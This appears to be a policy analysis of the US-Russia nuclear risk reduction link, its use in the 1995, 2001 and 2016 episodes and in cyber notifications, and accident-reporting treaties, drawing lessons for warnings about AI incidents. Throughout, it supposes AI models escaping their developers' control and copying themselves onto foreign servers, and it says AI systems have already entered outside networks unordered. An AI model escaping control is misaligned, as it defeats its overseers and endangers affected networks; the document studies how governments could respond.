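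An escaped AI model would be more like the accidental BrahMos launch than a planned test at Vandenberg. No one has decided in advance that the United States should tell Moscow about an escape, so a senior official would have to decide at the time. The Air Force's treaty instruction takes a similar approach when a base inspection raises a matter for which no agreed notification exists: staff should refer it up the chain of command. That is sensible during an inspection, but it would be slow while a model is spreading by the minute. Governments could provide the authority to notify by agreeing beforehand on a trigger and a format.

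The Air Force can postpone a launch, but a company that has lost control of a model cannot delay the incident until the notification is ready. The company would also have to tell its government before the government could notify other states, whereas the people who know about a missile test already work inside the system that sends the notice.

Timing is another difference that no agreement can remove. A launch notice arrives at least a day before the launch, but a warning about an AI accident can only be sent once the accident is discovered, which may be hours or weeks after it began. The first warning may also be wrong. A launch notice stays valid for four days without an update, but an AI warning might need correcting several times in one night as the company learns which networks the model has reached and whether attempts to shut it down are working.

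Part of such a warning could still follow a fixed form, with fields for the operator's name, the time of discovery, the networks known to be affected and a telephone number for technical questions. The description of what the model is doing and the advice on stopping it would be harder to standardise. The watch officer would probably need a specialist to help translate both, and there is no sign that the centre has one on shift.

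The message would also be harder for the receiver to check. A Russian officer can compare a launch notice with the next day's radar data, but has no similar way to check an assurance that an intrusion was accidental.

Planned AI tests are much more like missile launches, because the company can delay a test until the notice has gone out. The notice could use a short form and a validity period like the one for missiles. But the two governments would have to agree which tests carry enough risk of affecting another country to be worth announcing, which is much less obvious than whether a missile is being launched.

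## What the link did in crises and after the treaties lapsed

The centre has mostly handled routine work such as launch notices, which is weak evidence of how well it would cope in an emergency. Three episodes are better evidence. In 1995 Russia's early warning system treated a Norwegian rocket as a possible attack, although Norway had announced the launch. On 11 September 2001 the State Department used the link to explain an American military alert to Moscow. Since 2022 the two governments have kept the line open even though the treaty that accounted for most of its traffic has lapsed.

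### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was bigger than any of the more than 600 rockets previously launched from the site. Its flight path resembled that of a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. According to Russian press accounts in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), the Russian military thought an American attack might begin with a single Trident exploding at high altitude to blind Russian radars.

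Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch. Its notice of 21 December gave a window from 15 January to 10 February, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), but no exact time, because the launch depended on the weather. In the usual account, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov follow, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry, so the officers watching the radar did not know a rocket was coming.

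Yury Fokin, a Russian diplomat who headed a Foreign Ministry department, disputed this within days. He said his ministry had passed the notice to the Defence Ministry twice, on 28 and 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. Fokin had an obvious interest in blaming another ministry. But if he was right, the notice went astray inside the Defence Ministry, which also houses the Russian end of the NRRC link.

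This weakens one of the main arguments for the centres. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had arranged to send it through the Russian centre. They may be right, since the centre's staff regularly handled launch notices and would have known what to do with one. But the staff would still have had to get it to the radar officers, and that may have been the step that failed. The officers may also have heard about the launch and expected another small rocket.

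Nobody broke a rule by not using the centres. The 1988 launch agreement did not cover research rockets, and Norway was not a party to it. As a partner in the experiment, the United States could have sent Moscow a good-will message, but there is no sign that it did.

Accounts differ widely on how dangerous the alarm was. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told Russia Matters that the alarm was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later, and he rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, thinks the alarm reached the briefcase automatically but that the alert was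 over within minutes.

PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Moscow has never officially disclosed the details. The Russian military insisted that its system had worked properly by stopping the alarm in time. Podvig's version seems more likely than the dramatic one. He points out that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile. Some Russians also had reasons to play up the story. The war in Chechnya had damaged the army's reputation, and the forces that ran the early warning system were resisting a takeover by another branch.

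The confusion also spread beyond the military. The Russian news agency Interfax carried a false report that Russian forces had shot down a missile. The dollar rose briefly against the German mark, and Interfax took about 50 minutes to quote a second source with a more accurate account, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

A notice can be accurate, arrive weeks early and still fail. The episode does not show that the NRRC would have prevented the alarm, or that the alarm nearly started a war. The Independent reported that Russia and Norway closed the case as a "misunderstanding" after two meetings in Moscow. When Norway announced a similar launch in January 1999, a Russian spokesman calmly confirmed that the sensors had seen the rocket and that it posed no threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *NORWEGIAN MISSILE LAUNCH A "ROUTINE" EVENT THIS TIME* took this as a sign that the foreign and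 defence ministries were communicating better, though by then the radar crews also knew what such a rocket looked like.

### The message of 11 September 2001

When a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, it cut the military's usual line to Moscow. The United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale of readiness, and officials worried that Russia would take this as preparation for an attack. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told the NRRC to send a message to its Russian counterpart. The message gave the new alert level and said, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." A framed printout of the message hangs in the centre's office, according to TIME.

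The State Department cites this as an example of a goodwill message. In its 2012 account, the department exaggerated slightly by placing American forces at their "highest alert level", which would have been DEFCON 1.

President Vladimir Putin telephoned the White House while President George W. Bush was still in the air, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, took the call in a bunker. Putin told her that Russia was not putting its troops on alert and was "standing down", according to China Daily's *US-Russia forge new alliance out of terrorist strikes* (2001). In October, Bush said that Putin had known about the American alert and had stopped a set of Russian exercises to keep things simple, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shanghai* (2001).

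A month later, Bush told Texan high school students that in the old days Russia would have answered the alert with one of its own (*Remarks With President Vladimir Putin of Russia*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2001). Each president might then have escalated further, he said, until there were two conflicts instead of one.

Armitage's message was meant to prevent this sort of escalation, but it is hard to tell how much it helped. Bush did not say how Putin had learned of the alert, and he credited better relations between the two countries without mentioning the link. Neither the State Department nor Gottemoeller and Zhukov say what time the centre sent the message, so it may have arrived after Putin's call. Putin could also have heard about the alert from Russian intelligence, or guessed.

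The link was not the only way to reach Moscow, although TIME calls it the one line left standing. Putin reached Rice by telephone. Soon after the attacks, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had also spoken by telephone with Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary.

Even Russia's restraint is in some doubt. A news report from the time, the Irish Examiner's *Russia puts troops on alert*, contradicts what Putin told Rice. Russia may have taken a brief precaution before standing down, or the reporter may have been wrong.

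The episode is better evidence that the link is practical than that it prevented a crisis. During a national emergency, a senior official could use a line set up for treaty notifications to send a message nobody had planned for, and the staff on shift knew how to send it. The message also went to the Defence Ministry, where misreading the American alert would have done the most harm.

But few emergency messages would be easier for a government to write than this one. The United States knew the reason for its own decision, and Russian officers could see that reason on television. A government that had to warn others about an escaped AI model would probably have neither advantage.

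### The link after New START

Shortly after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia declared a "special duty regime" for its strategic nuclear forces. The United States did not change its nuclear alert level and postponed a test of an intercontinental missile. Both countries kept sending notifications under New START. In 2022, the last full year in which both did so, the United States sent 1,182 and Russia sent 891. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that these messages helped clear up possible misunderstandings about the movements of nuclear forces in a very tense year.

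In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Russia's notices under the treaty soon stopped. The United States voluntarily kept sending its own until June, hoping to persuade Russia to resume. When a Russian newspaper asked Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, about later American arms control proposals, he said the situation was "not conducive to the exchange of notifications". Officials told TIME that year that Russian notifications would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. Russia had sent a little over 1,000 a year before the suspension, so that would leave about two a week.

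The line stayed open. Ryabkov confirmed that the two sides still tested their communication channels, and a State Department official told TIME that day-to-day contact had "continued unabated". In December 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) described the American centre as still handling notifications around the clock, including those for missile launches.

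New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint* noted that the United States and Russia had no nuclear arms control agreement between them for the first time in decades. The agreements on the centres and on launch notices remained, but these do not limit weapons.

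No public count appears to exist of the messages sent over the link in late 2026. They probably include service messages about the equipment and notices of missile launches, since Russian officials have said they remain committed to those notices. A few notices under two older treaties on underground nuclear explosions may also continue. The tests run every two hours must now outnumber all other messages on the Moscow line many times over.

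Both offices have other work that justifies their existence without this traffic. The American centre serves other partners. The Russian one, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, also handles, among other things, notifications under two agreements from the 1990s that limit forces and exercises near China's borders with Russia and three Central Asian states. This other work probably makes it easier to keep people on shift when relations between Washington and Moscow are bad.

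New agreements could add to the messages the link carries. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated the 1985 formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks. They also gave no timetable, and Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

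The statement could still matter, mainly because Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The United States also has proposals it could put forward again. Earlier in 2026 it suggested launch notices and a crisis communication arrangement among the five recognised nuclear powers, but the Congressional Research Service reports that they had not agreed to these by May. In July China tested a submarine-launched missile, reportedly after giving Washington little notice.

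A lack of staff and money may be as much of an obstacle to replacing New START as diplomacy. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that budget cuts at the State Department and other agencies have left the United States less able to carry out a successor, even if the politics improved.

### Do notification links reduce risk?

Gottemoeller and Zhukov base their case mainly on predictability. Each side learns what the other's normal activity looks like from regular notifications in agreed formats. If a bomber leaves its base and a notice explains the flight, analysts have less to guess about. In a crisis, this should make it easier to tell deliberate threats from movements that mean nothing. The secure line also gives the receiver confidence that a message really came from the other government, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov think matters more now that false information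 spreads so easily.

This is plausible, and it would explain why thousands of routine messages might be more useful than a rarely used hotline. But they concede that the connection between openness and security is "not axiomatic". A government could send a false notice to cover an attack. Once both sides are used to regular messages, either might mistake a gap caused by a broken computer for a sign of hostile intent.

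The argument is hard to test, mainly because nobody can know what would have happened on 11 September without Armitage's message. The absence of nuclear war since the centres opened in 1988 proves little, because there was also none from the end of the Second World War until then. Gottemoeller and Zhukov know this, so they compare 1995, when the parties did not use the centres, with 2001, when they did. The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differ in nearly everything else. In 1995, Norway announced a scientific launch a month ahead. In 2001, the United States explained its own alert to a president who wanted to help, during an emergency that the whole world was watching. Two cases are also a small sample, and governments are more likely to publicise a message that went well than one that the recipient ignored.

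A more serious limit is that the link could do little about deliberate threats. In 2022 it carried more than 2,000 New START notifications while Russian leaders were making veiled nuclear threats over Ukraine. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reply that the centres were meant to deal only with accidents and misunderstandings. That is a fair defence of the design, but the threats were the nuclear danger that most worried governments that year. Russia also turned the notifications into something to bargain with by setting conditions for returning to New START.

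Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that whether the centres reduce risk depends on who reads the messages and how those readers react. The 1995 incident is more useful here than message counts, because it shows that a notice can reach a government without reaching the people who need it.

The evidence suggests that the link is reliable and can carry an unplanned message in an emergency, and both governments have kept it running through the worst period in their relations since the Cold War. It probably helps a little, at low cost, but no one knows whether it has ever prevented a nuclear crisis. Exercises could provide better evidence than more anecdotes. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the United States and Russia hold crisis communication exercises to show the other nuclear powers how messages should move within a government. A drill that timed a message all the way to the radar officers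 would test the part of the chain that failed in 1995.

### Getting an AI warning to the right people

In 1995 it was at least obvious who needed the notice. After an AI incident, two groups may need a warning, and they may work far apart. The engineers running the affected network would need to know how to block the model, and the officials deciding whether their country was under attack would need to know that no government had ordered what the model did. The existing link to Moscow suits the officials better than the engineers. The two governments would have to agree in advance which offices on each side should get a warning. The sender could then ask for confirmation that the warning had reached those offices, not just the watch centre.

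The warning should also describe the incident as it will look to the receiver. Radar officers in 1995 needed to know that a large object on a path like a Trident's would show up on their screens, and the rocket's scientific purpose was of little use to them. Engineers defending a network would similarly want to know when the intrusion began, which addresses it was coming from and what the model tended to do once inside, so that they could match the warning to their own logs. A warning that said only that an AI system had malfunctioned would give them little help.

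Keeping an AI link staffed would be harder than keeping the Moscow line open has been since 2023. With luck, a link only for serious AI incidents would carry a handful of messages a year, or none. Each government would have to keep paying staff to wait by it, and a finance ministry seeking savings or a leader seeking a way to protest might find it easy to cut. Putting the link in an existing centre would help, because other agreements would already keep that office open.

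Regular messages, such as notices of planned tests, would also help each side notice quickly if the other stopped reporting. The United States could tell almost immediately when Russia stopped sending New START notifications, because it had been receiving more than two a day. If a government quietly stopped reporting AI incidents over a link that normally carried no messages, the other side might not find out until an incident reached its own networks without warning.

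## Cyber incidents on the nuclear link since 2013

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the nuclear link for messages about cyber incidents. These messages are closer to an AI warning than anything else the link has carried. Both an intrusion and an escaped AI model can spread through software that private companies run, cross borders in minutes and look like an attack even if no government ordered one. The two governments easily agreed to add cyber incidents but have rarely used the link for them, and their best-documented exchange was an American accusation and a Russian denial.

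### What the two presidents agreed

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the arrangement on 17 June 2013, at a G8 summit in Northern Ireland, after two years of talks between their governments. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, a fact sheet on the agreement, describes three lines of communication:

- **Technical exchange.** The US Computer Emergency Readiness Team, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart would regularly share information about malware and other signs of intrusion that seemed to come from each other's territory. This was meant to help engineers block threats early.
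- **Formal inquiries.** Either government could use the NRRC link to ask the other about "cybersecurity incidents of national concern". The aim was to stop a misunderstood incident from escalating.
- **A telephone line for crises.** The White House's cybersecurity coordinator could speak directly to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The line would be part of the existing leaders' hotline.

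Engineers and senior officials each have their own line, with the NRRC at a level between them. On paper, this arrangement addresses a problem exposed in 1995, when notice of a Norwegian rocket launch reached the Russian government but not the radar officers.

The fact sheet describes the NRRC's role as making inquiries. An inquiry, unlike a launch notice, is a request for the other government to explain something the sender has already seen. The presidents' joint statement (White House, 2013) more broadly covers "urgent communications" that can reduce the risk of misperception and conflict, so a government could also use the link to report its own accident.

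In the joint statement, the presidents "authorized the use" of the link. They needed no new treaty, because the 1987 agreement already left room for added messages, and no new office, because both centres had staff on duty around the clock. A joint working group on cyber threats first met in Washington that November. Four months later Russia annexed Crimea, and the NRRC line carried no cyber message until the autumn of 2016.

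### The election message of 2016

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the NRRC link to complain to Moscow about hacking. Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails and probed election systems in many states. The best public record of the exchange is the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on how the administration responded, although parts of it remain secret.

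The message was the last of at least five direct warnings. In August, the CIA director warned the head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). On 5 September, Obama confronted Putin in person at a summit in China, and Putin denied any interference. On 7 October, Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a letter for Putin that threatened severe economic consequences. Rice described Putin's reply as "denial and obfuscation".

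Rice told the committee that the administration then used the NRRC as well because Russian officials often complained that Washington was not using the standard channels. She thought a message over the link would answer that complaint without escalating the dispute. The administration believed it had already delivered its warning in September, so it seems to have used the link mainly to remove an excuse, without expecting to tell Moscow much that was new.

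The first message referred to the scanning of state election systems and to a public statement of 7 October in which the US government blamed Russia. A senior official told NBC News that it also included the sentence "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace," as NBC Philadelphia reported. The United States later sent technical details of the hacking. Russia replied that it had no connection with the activity and had been a victim of some of it. The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The others may have been acknowledgements.

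Russian officials give a different account. Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, called the first message vague and said it repeated press reports. A second message, with specific internet addresses, came only in early 2017, he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). Khramov claimed that Russia gave "exhaustive answers" and that Washington did not follow up on them. But *Russian Cyber Hacks on U.S. Electoral System Far Wider Than Previously Known* (Riley and Robertson, 2017) cites two people familiar with the exchange who said the White House had offered detailed documents in October 2016.

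Russian investigators could have done little with a general complaint, and if Khramov is right, they received the addresses only after the election. He had an obvious motive to make the American request look inadequate, but the committee's account also describes a first message followed by a more technical one.

There is little clear evidence that the warnings affected the hacking. Riley and Robertson's sources said that Russia asked for more information and promised to investigate while the intrusions continued. According to a leaked US intelligence document, Russian military intelligence tried to gain control of 122 local officials' computers only days before the vote. CyberScoop reported that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee in November that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". Rice also thought the warnings had deterred Russia from doing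 more, though she admitted she could not be sure. A former official gave Riley and Robertson another explanation, that the hackers had never gained the access they needed to disrupt the vote. Even if the warnings did help, Obama's conversation with Putin is a more likely cause than the fifth message in the series.

The message also mixed a request for an explanation with a threat. One intelligence official called it "muddled" because it set no clear limit and named no consequences. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on the blog Electrospaces, argues that the line was meant for technical information about intrusions and that a call between foreign ministers would have suited a political warning better. But the post points out that governments prefer writing when exact wording matters, and that the leaders' hotline probably seemed too dramatic.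 The NRRC was a reasonable choice for a written message, but an official who receives a question together with a reference to the law of war is likely to treat the entire message as a threat.

The two governments later argued over whether to publish the exchange. In 2018 Nikolai Murashov, an official at the FSB's computer incident centre, said Russia would publish it if Washington consented, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election 'Interference'* (2018). The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, repeated the offer beside the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, in December 2019. Lavrov also complained that Russia's own appeals for evidence had "zero response", according to the State Department's transcript, *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo and Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov* (2019). RFE/RL reported that Pompeo rejected the idea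 of publishing the exchange.

By then the message was no longer fully confidential. The White House confirmed in November 2016 that it had sent the message, and by 19 December anonymous officials had given NBC some of the wording. A government deciding whether to admit an AI accident over the same link would have to assume that its admission might become public within two months.

### The European scheme and SolarWinds

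The American centre also sends and receives cyber messages under a voluntary scheme of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia. The members adopted eleven measures in December 2013 and five more in 2016. They promised to share information about threats, consult one another to avoid misunderstandings and name contacts for other governments. By 2023, 56 of the 57 had named at least one contact, according to the OSCE.

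Messages travel over the OSCE's *Communications Network*, an encrypted system that also carries arms control notifications. The Netherlands set it up in 1992, and it now has about 150 terminals in almost all the members' capitals. The OSCE also regularly checks the list of contacts. Some checks are simple questions to test whether anyone answers, and others are complex scenarios that people from several countries have to work through together.

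Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the notification scheme was first used in "fall 2020", to report the SolarWinds intrusion. Russian intelligence had used Orion, network management software made by the American company SolarWinds, to get into its customers' systems. The date of the notice is doubtful. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, records that on 13 December the agency ordered government departments to disconnect affected devices. A notice sent in autumn would therefore almost certainly date from the week or so after that order.

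But Gottemoeller and Zhukov also describe the scheme as a way to share information on who was responsible, and in mid-December the United States had not yet publicly blamed anyone. It called the intrusion "likely of Russian origin" on 5 January 2021 and formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, on 15 April, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). Either the first notice reported the intrusion without naming a culprit, or it went out in 2021. The "fall 2020" date comes from a 2023 interview with the centre's director, who may have misremembered slightly.

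On either date, the notification served a different purpose from the 2016 message. The United States was telling other countries about an intrusion that might also affect them, and they could check their own networks without first agreeing on who was to blame. Many AI warnings could work the same way. If a model escaped and began copying itself onto servers around the world, most of the governments that needed to know would be neither responsible for the escape nor accusing another state of causing it.

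### Twenty-six messages in six years

From 2017 to 2022 the American centre handled 26 cyber notifications over the line to Moscow and the OSCE scheme combined. That is about one every twelve weeks, and fewer than one in a thousand of all its messages. At least 14 of the 26 came in a single year. Some of the earliest may have been the last messages of the election exchange, which Lavrov said ran until November 2017.

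There were many cyber incidents. In 2016 alone, according to one of Riley and Robertson's sources, Russian hackers got into systems in 39 American states. But the link carried few messages about such incidents, mostly because a cyber inquiry is awkward to send and even more awkward to answer.

An inquiry about a serious intrusion usually goes to the government the sender suspects. If that government is guilty, it would have to confess to answer honestly, and it can deny involvement with almost no consequences. The 2013 arrangement does not oblige it to answer truthfully or to let anyone check, so the United States had no good way to test Moscow's claim that it was also a victim. After one or two such replies, officials could reasonably conclude that further inquiries were a waste of time.

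The sender may also be unsure whom to accuse. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, told the Senate committee that as of 1 October 2016 the administration had still not decided to blame Russia publicly. Avril Haines, the deputy national security adviser, said officials wanted to be certain so they would not have to retract any of the statement. With SolarWinds, four months passed between the order to disconnect devices and the formal naming of the SVR, a reasonable delay for an accusation but much too long for a link meant to prevent escalation.

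Much of the evidence is held outside the federal government. A contractor who worked two or three days a week for the Illinois board of elections noticed data leaving the network. In Florida and California, investigators found traces of the hackers in systems run by a private company. Some states gave federal investigators only limited help, and the federal government had no direct authority over their election systems. The SolarWinds breach affected nine federal agencies and about 100 private organisations, according to EuRepoC (2024), a European research project that records cyber incidents.

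A government that has good evidence may not want to send it. Telling Moscow which addresses the hackers were using would also show the hackers what the United States had detected. Unless the model itself is evading detection, this is less of a problem with an AI accident, because no one on the other side is trying to hide.

### The case for keeping a quiet line

The cyber line has carried few messages, but like a fire alarm, it may be worth its cost even if it is rarely used. It costs very little because the centre would be open anyway.

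The link assures each side of who sent a message, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov consider valuable in any crisis. This assurance matters more during a cyberattack, because an intruder may be able to read or forge ordinary email. The Russians argued about what the 2016 message contained and how well Washington followed it up, but they did not dispute that it came from the US government. Washington also did not have to find out whom to call.

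The link has also lasted longer than the more political arrangements around it. A separate working group of American and Russian security officials cooperated against criminal hackers until early 2022, and Khramov credits it with helping to eliminate an international hacking group. He says the White House stopped taking part in the working group in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine (Interfax, 2025). The 2013 link evidently stayed open, although TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity* might suggest that it closed too. In December 2024 Gamberini still listed international cyber incidents among the subjects the American centre handled.

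Readiness is a good reason to keep the line, but that does not mean the messages would achieve much. The working group may have achieved more in its short life because both governments had a reason to pursue the same criminals. They might cooperate in the same way on AI incidents that neither wanted, such as a terrorist group misusing a model.

### What carries over to AI

The United States and Russia could easily repeat the legal and practical steps of 2013. The two presidents could add AI incidents to the link in a joint statement, and the watch officers could start the next day with their existing equipment, though they would still need an agreed message format.

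The three separate lines are also worth copying, because engineers and senior officials need different parts of a warning. The 2016 message shows what can go wrong when one document has to serve several purposes.

The technical line would be harder to copy. In 2013 both countries already had computer emergency teams that did similar work and could read each other's data. The countries could use these teams for the part of an AI incident that looks like an ordinary intrusion, such as the addresses it comes from. But the teams may know little about why the model is behaving as it is or whether shutting down one copy will stop the others, which the developer is more likely to know.

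Agreeing on terms could take a long time. In the 2013 measures, the OSCE's members said they would try, in the longer term, to produce an agreed glossary of cyber terms. Ten years later Serbia had built a website with more than 2,000 terms taken from national documents, but there was no plan to agree on common definitions. AI is a newer subject with less settled vocabulary. Two governments that wanted a warning link soon would do better to agree on a few plain questions, such as what the AI system has reached and whether anyone can stop it, than to wait for a definition of "loss of control".

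### Confessions and accusations

The most important message for an AI link to carry is "our system did this, and we did not order it". None of the known messages about cyber incidents was of this kind. In 2016 the United States accused Russia, and in its message about SolarWinds it reported what someone else had done.

A state should find a confession easier to receive than an accusation, because it doesn't have to admit anything or investigate its own agencies. The sender has already identified whose system was responsible, which took months after SolarWinds, and the developer may have records that the victim could never get. The receiver can also use much of the message without trusting the sender. For example, engineers can block the addresses a model is attacking from, whether or not the attack was an accident.

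The claim that nobody ordered the attack would be much harder to check. Putin has suggested that criminals in Russia might have carried out the election hacking without the state's approval. A government could use "our AI did it" in the same way, admitting where an attack came from while denying responsibility for it. Its behaviour would be the best guide to its honesty. An admission made before the victim complains, with details that help to stop the damage, is more believable than one made a week later in response to an accusation. But an attacker could also send an early and partly useful warning as cover.

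Accusing Russia was politically awkward for Obama, but it did not require him to admit that an American agency or company had done anything wrong. Such an admission could expose a company to lawsuits and its government to demands for compensation, and it might reveal a weakness that other attackers could exploit. Officials would be tempted to wait, hoping the company would regain control before anyone noticed. Governments may therefore be least willing to send the messages that would be easiest to act on.

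In some incidents the victim will notice first, and its government will have to make contact. In these cases the inquiry of 2013 could be more useful for AI than it has been for espionage, provided the sender leaves out the threat. Washington might write that an intrusion appears to come from servers in Russia, list the addresses and ask whether a Russian company has lost control of a system. AI systems have already entered outside networks without anyone ordering it, so this would be a genuine question. An innocent government could also reply with more than a flat denial, as long as it could find out from the company what had happened.

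## Treaties that oblige states to report accidents

Governments have little reason to volunteer news of their own accidents, but two agreements oblige them to report some. Under the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the United States and Russia must tell each other about incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon or look like an attack. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, more than 130 countries must report radioactive releases that could affect their neighbours. Both agreements had to define which accidents were serious enough to report, and an agreement on AI incidents would have to do the same.

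### The 1971 agreement

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the accidents agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Early conversations alongside the main negotiations showed that both sides worried about accidental war. The delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the leaders' hotline. The agreement took effect when the two governments signed it on 30 September 1971, and it has no end date.

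Apart from missile launches, it requires an immediate message in two situations:

- A nuclear weapon might go off. Article 2 covers any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident involving a possible detonation" that could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it safe or destroy it.
- A warning system picks up something strange. Article 3 covers unidentified objects that missile warning systems detect, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Again, there has to be a possible risk of nuclear war.

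The words "unexplained" and "possible" mean a government need not identify a cause or wait for an explosion before it sends a message.

Article 3 is the more unusual of the two because it obliges a state to report what it observes as well as what it causes. A Russian radar officer who sees an unidentified object may be looking at an American missile, another country's rocket or a fault in his own equipment. His government is supposed to tell Washington before it knows which, and Washington may be able to explain the object.

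This article appears to have covered both the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, but there is no public sign that Moscow sent a notice either time. Each government judges for itself whether an object could create a risk of war. Telling a rival about a false alarm would also reveal a weakness in the warning system, and officers with minutes to assess a possible attack have more urgent work than sending a notice. Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are classified, so it is hard to say how often either side has used the agreement.

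Under the agreement, the parties send urgent messages over the leaders' hotline. The 1987 protocol left accident reports on the hotline, so the NRRC has no standing duty to send them.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, found radiation they could not explain, and managers evacuated about 800 people. According to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, high readings soon appeared elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland, and weather analyses showed that the wind had carried the radioactive material from the east.

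Soviet officials told the Scandinavians for six hours that nothing had happened, Time reported. At nine that evening, a Moscow newsreader named the plant and admitted damage to a reactor in a four-sentence statement, but did not say when the accident had happened, what had caused it or whether any radiation had escaped. UPI (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident.

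That summer, experts from 62 countries drafted the convention in under four weeks at the Vienna headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. It entered into force on 27 October 1986 and has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

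The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) lists the facilities and activities it covers, such as reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear fuel. A government has to report accidents at its own sites and at private companies under its jurisdiction. The duty applies if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

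The government must then notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. Fuller information has to follow "promptly". The convention does not turn either word into a number of hours, nor does it specify whether the clock starts with the accident or with its discovery. The fuller report has eight parts:

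1. the time, place and nature of the accident
2. the facility or activity involved
3. the "assumed or established" cause, and how the accident may develop
4. the general characteristics of the release, such as its quantity and composition
5. the weather and water conditions that will carry it
6. the results of environmental monitoring
7. protective measures outside the site
8. the predicted behaviour of the release over time

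A government sends only the data it has and adds more at intervals, as an AI warning would also have to allow.

The IAEA passes each notice to other governments, supplies details on request and keeps a list of national contacts, who must be reachable at all times. The emergency centre it set up for this work began formal operation in 1989 (IAEA, 1998). By 1996 there were 245 national contact points, and the largest exercises had involved up to 50 staff, several governments and other international organisations.

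Accidents with nuclear weapons are the main exception. Governments "may" report them but don't have to. Until the day before the experts' final meeting, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. India's delegate replied that the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report if weapons accidents were as unlikely as they claimed. China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all said they would report such accidents voluntarily. France's delegate added that a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its security. Governments negotiating over AI would probably want a similar exception for military systems.

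### Disagreements over the threshold

Several delegations thought the threshold was too vague. The Dutch expert complained that the country with the accident would decide both whether a release was significant and how likely it was to reach another country. His Swiss colleague recalled that after Chernobyl, European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently. Italy's delegate refused to join the consensus.

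Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed that a government should also have to notify others if an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. The Swiss expert argued that this would give neighbouring countries time to prepare in case the wind changed. Some delegations objected that the proposal went beyond the group's mandate, and it failed. The Dutch expert accepted the final text on the understanding that such an accident would require notification anyway, but this is not written into the treaty.

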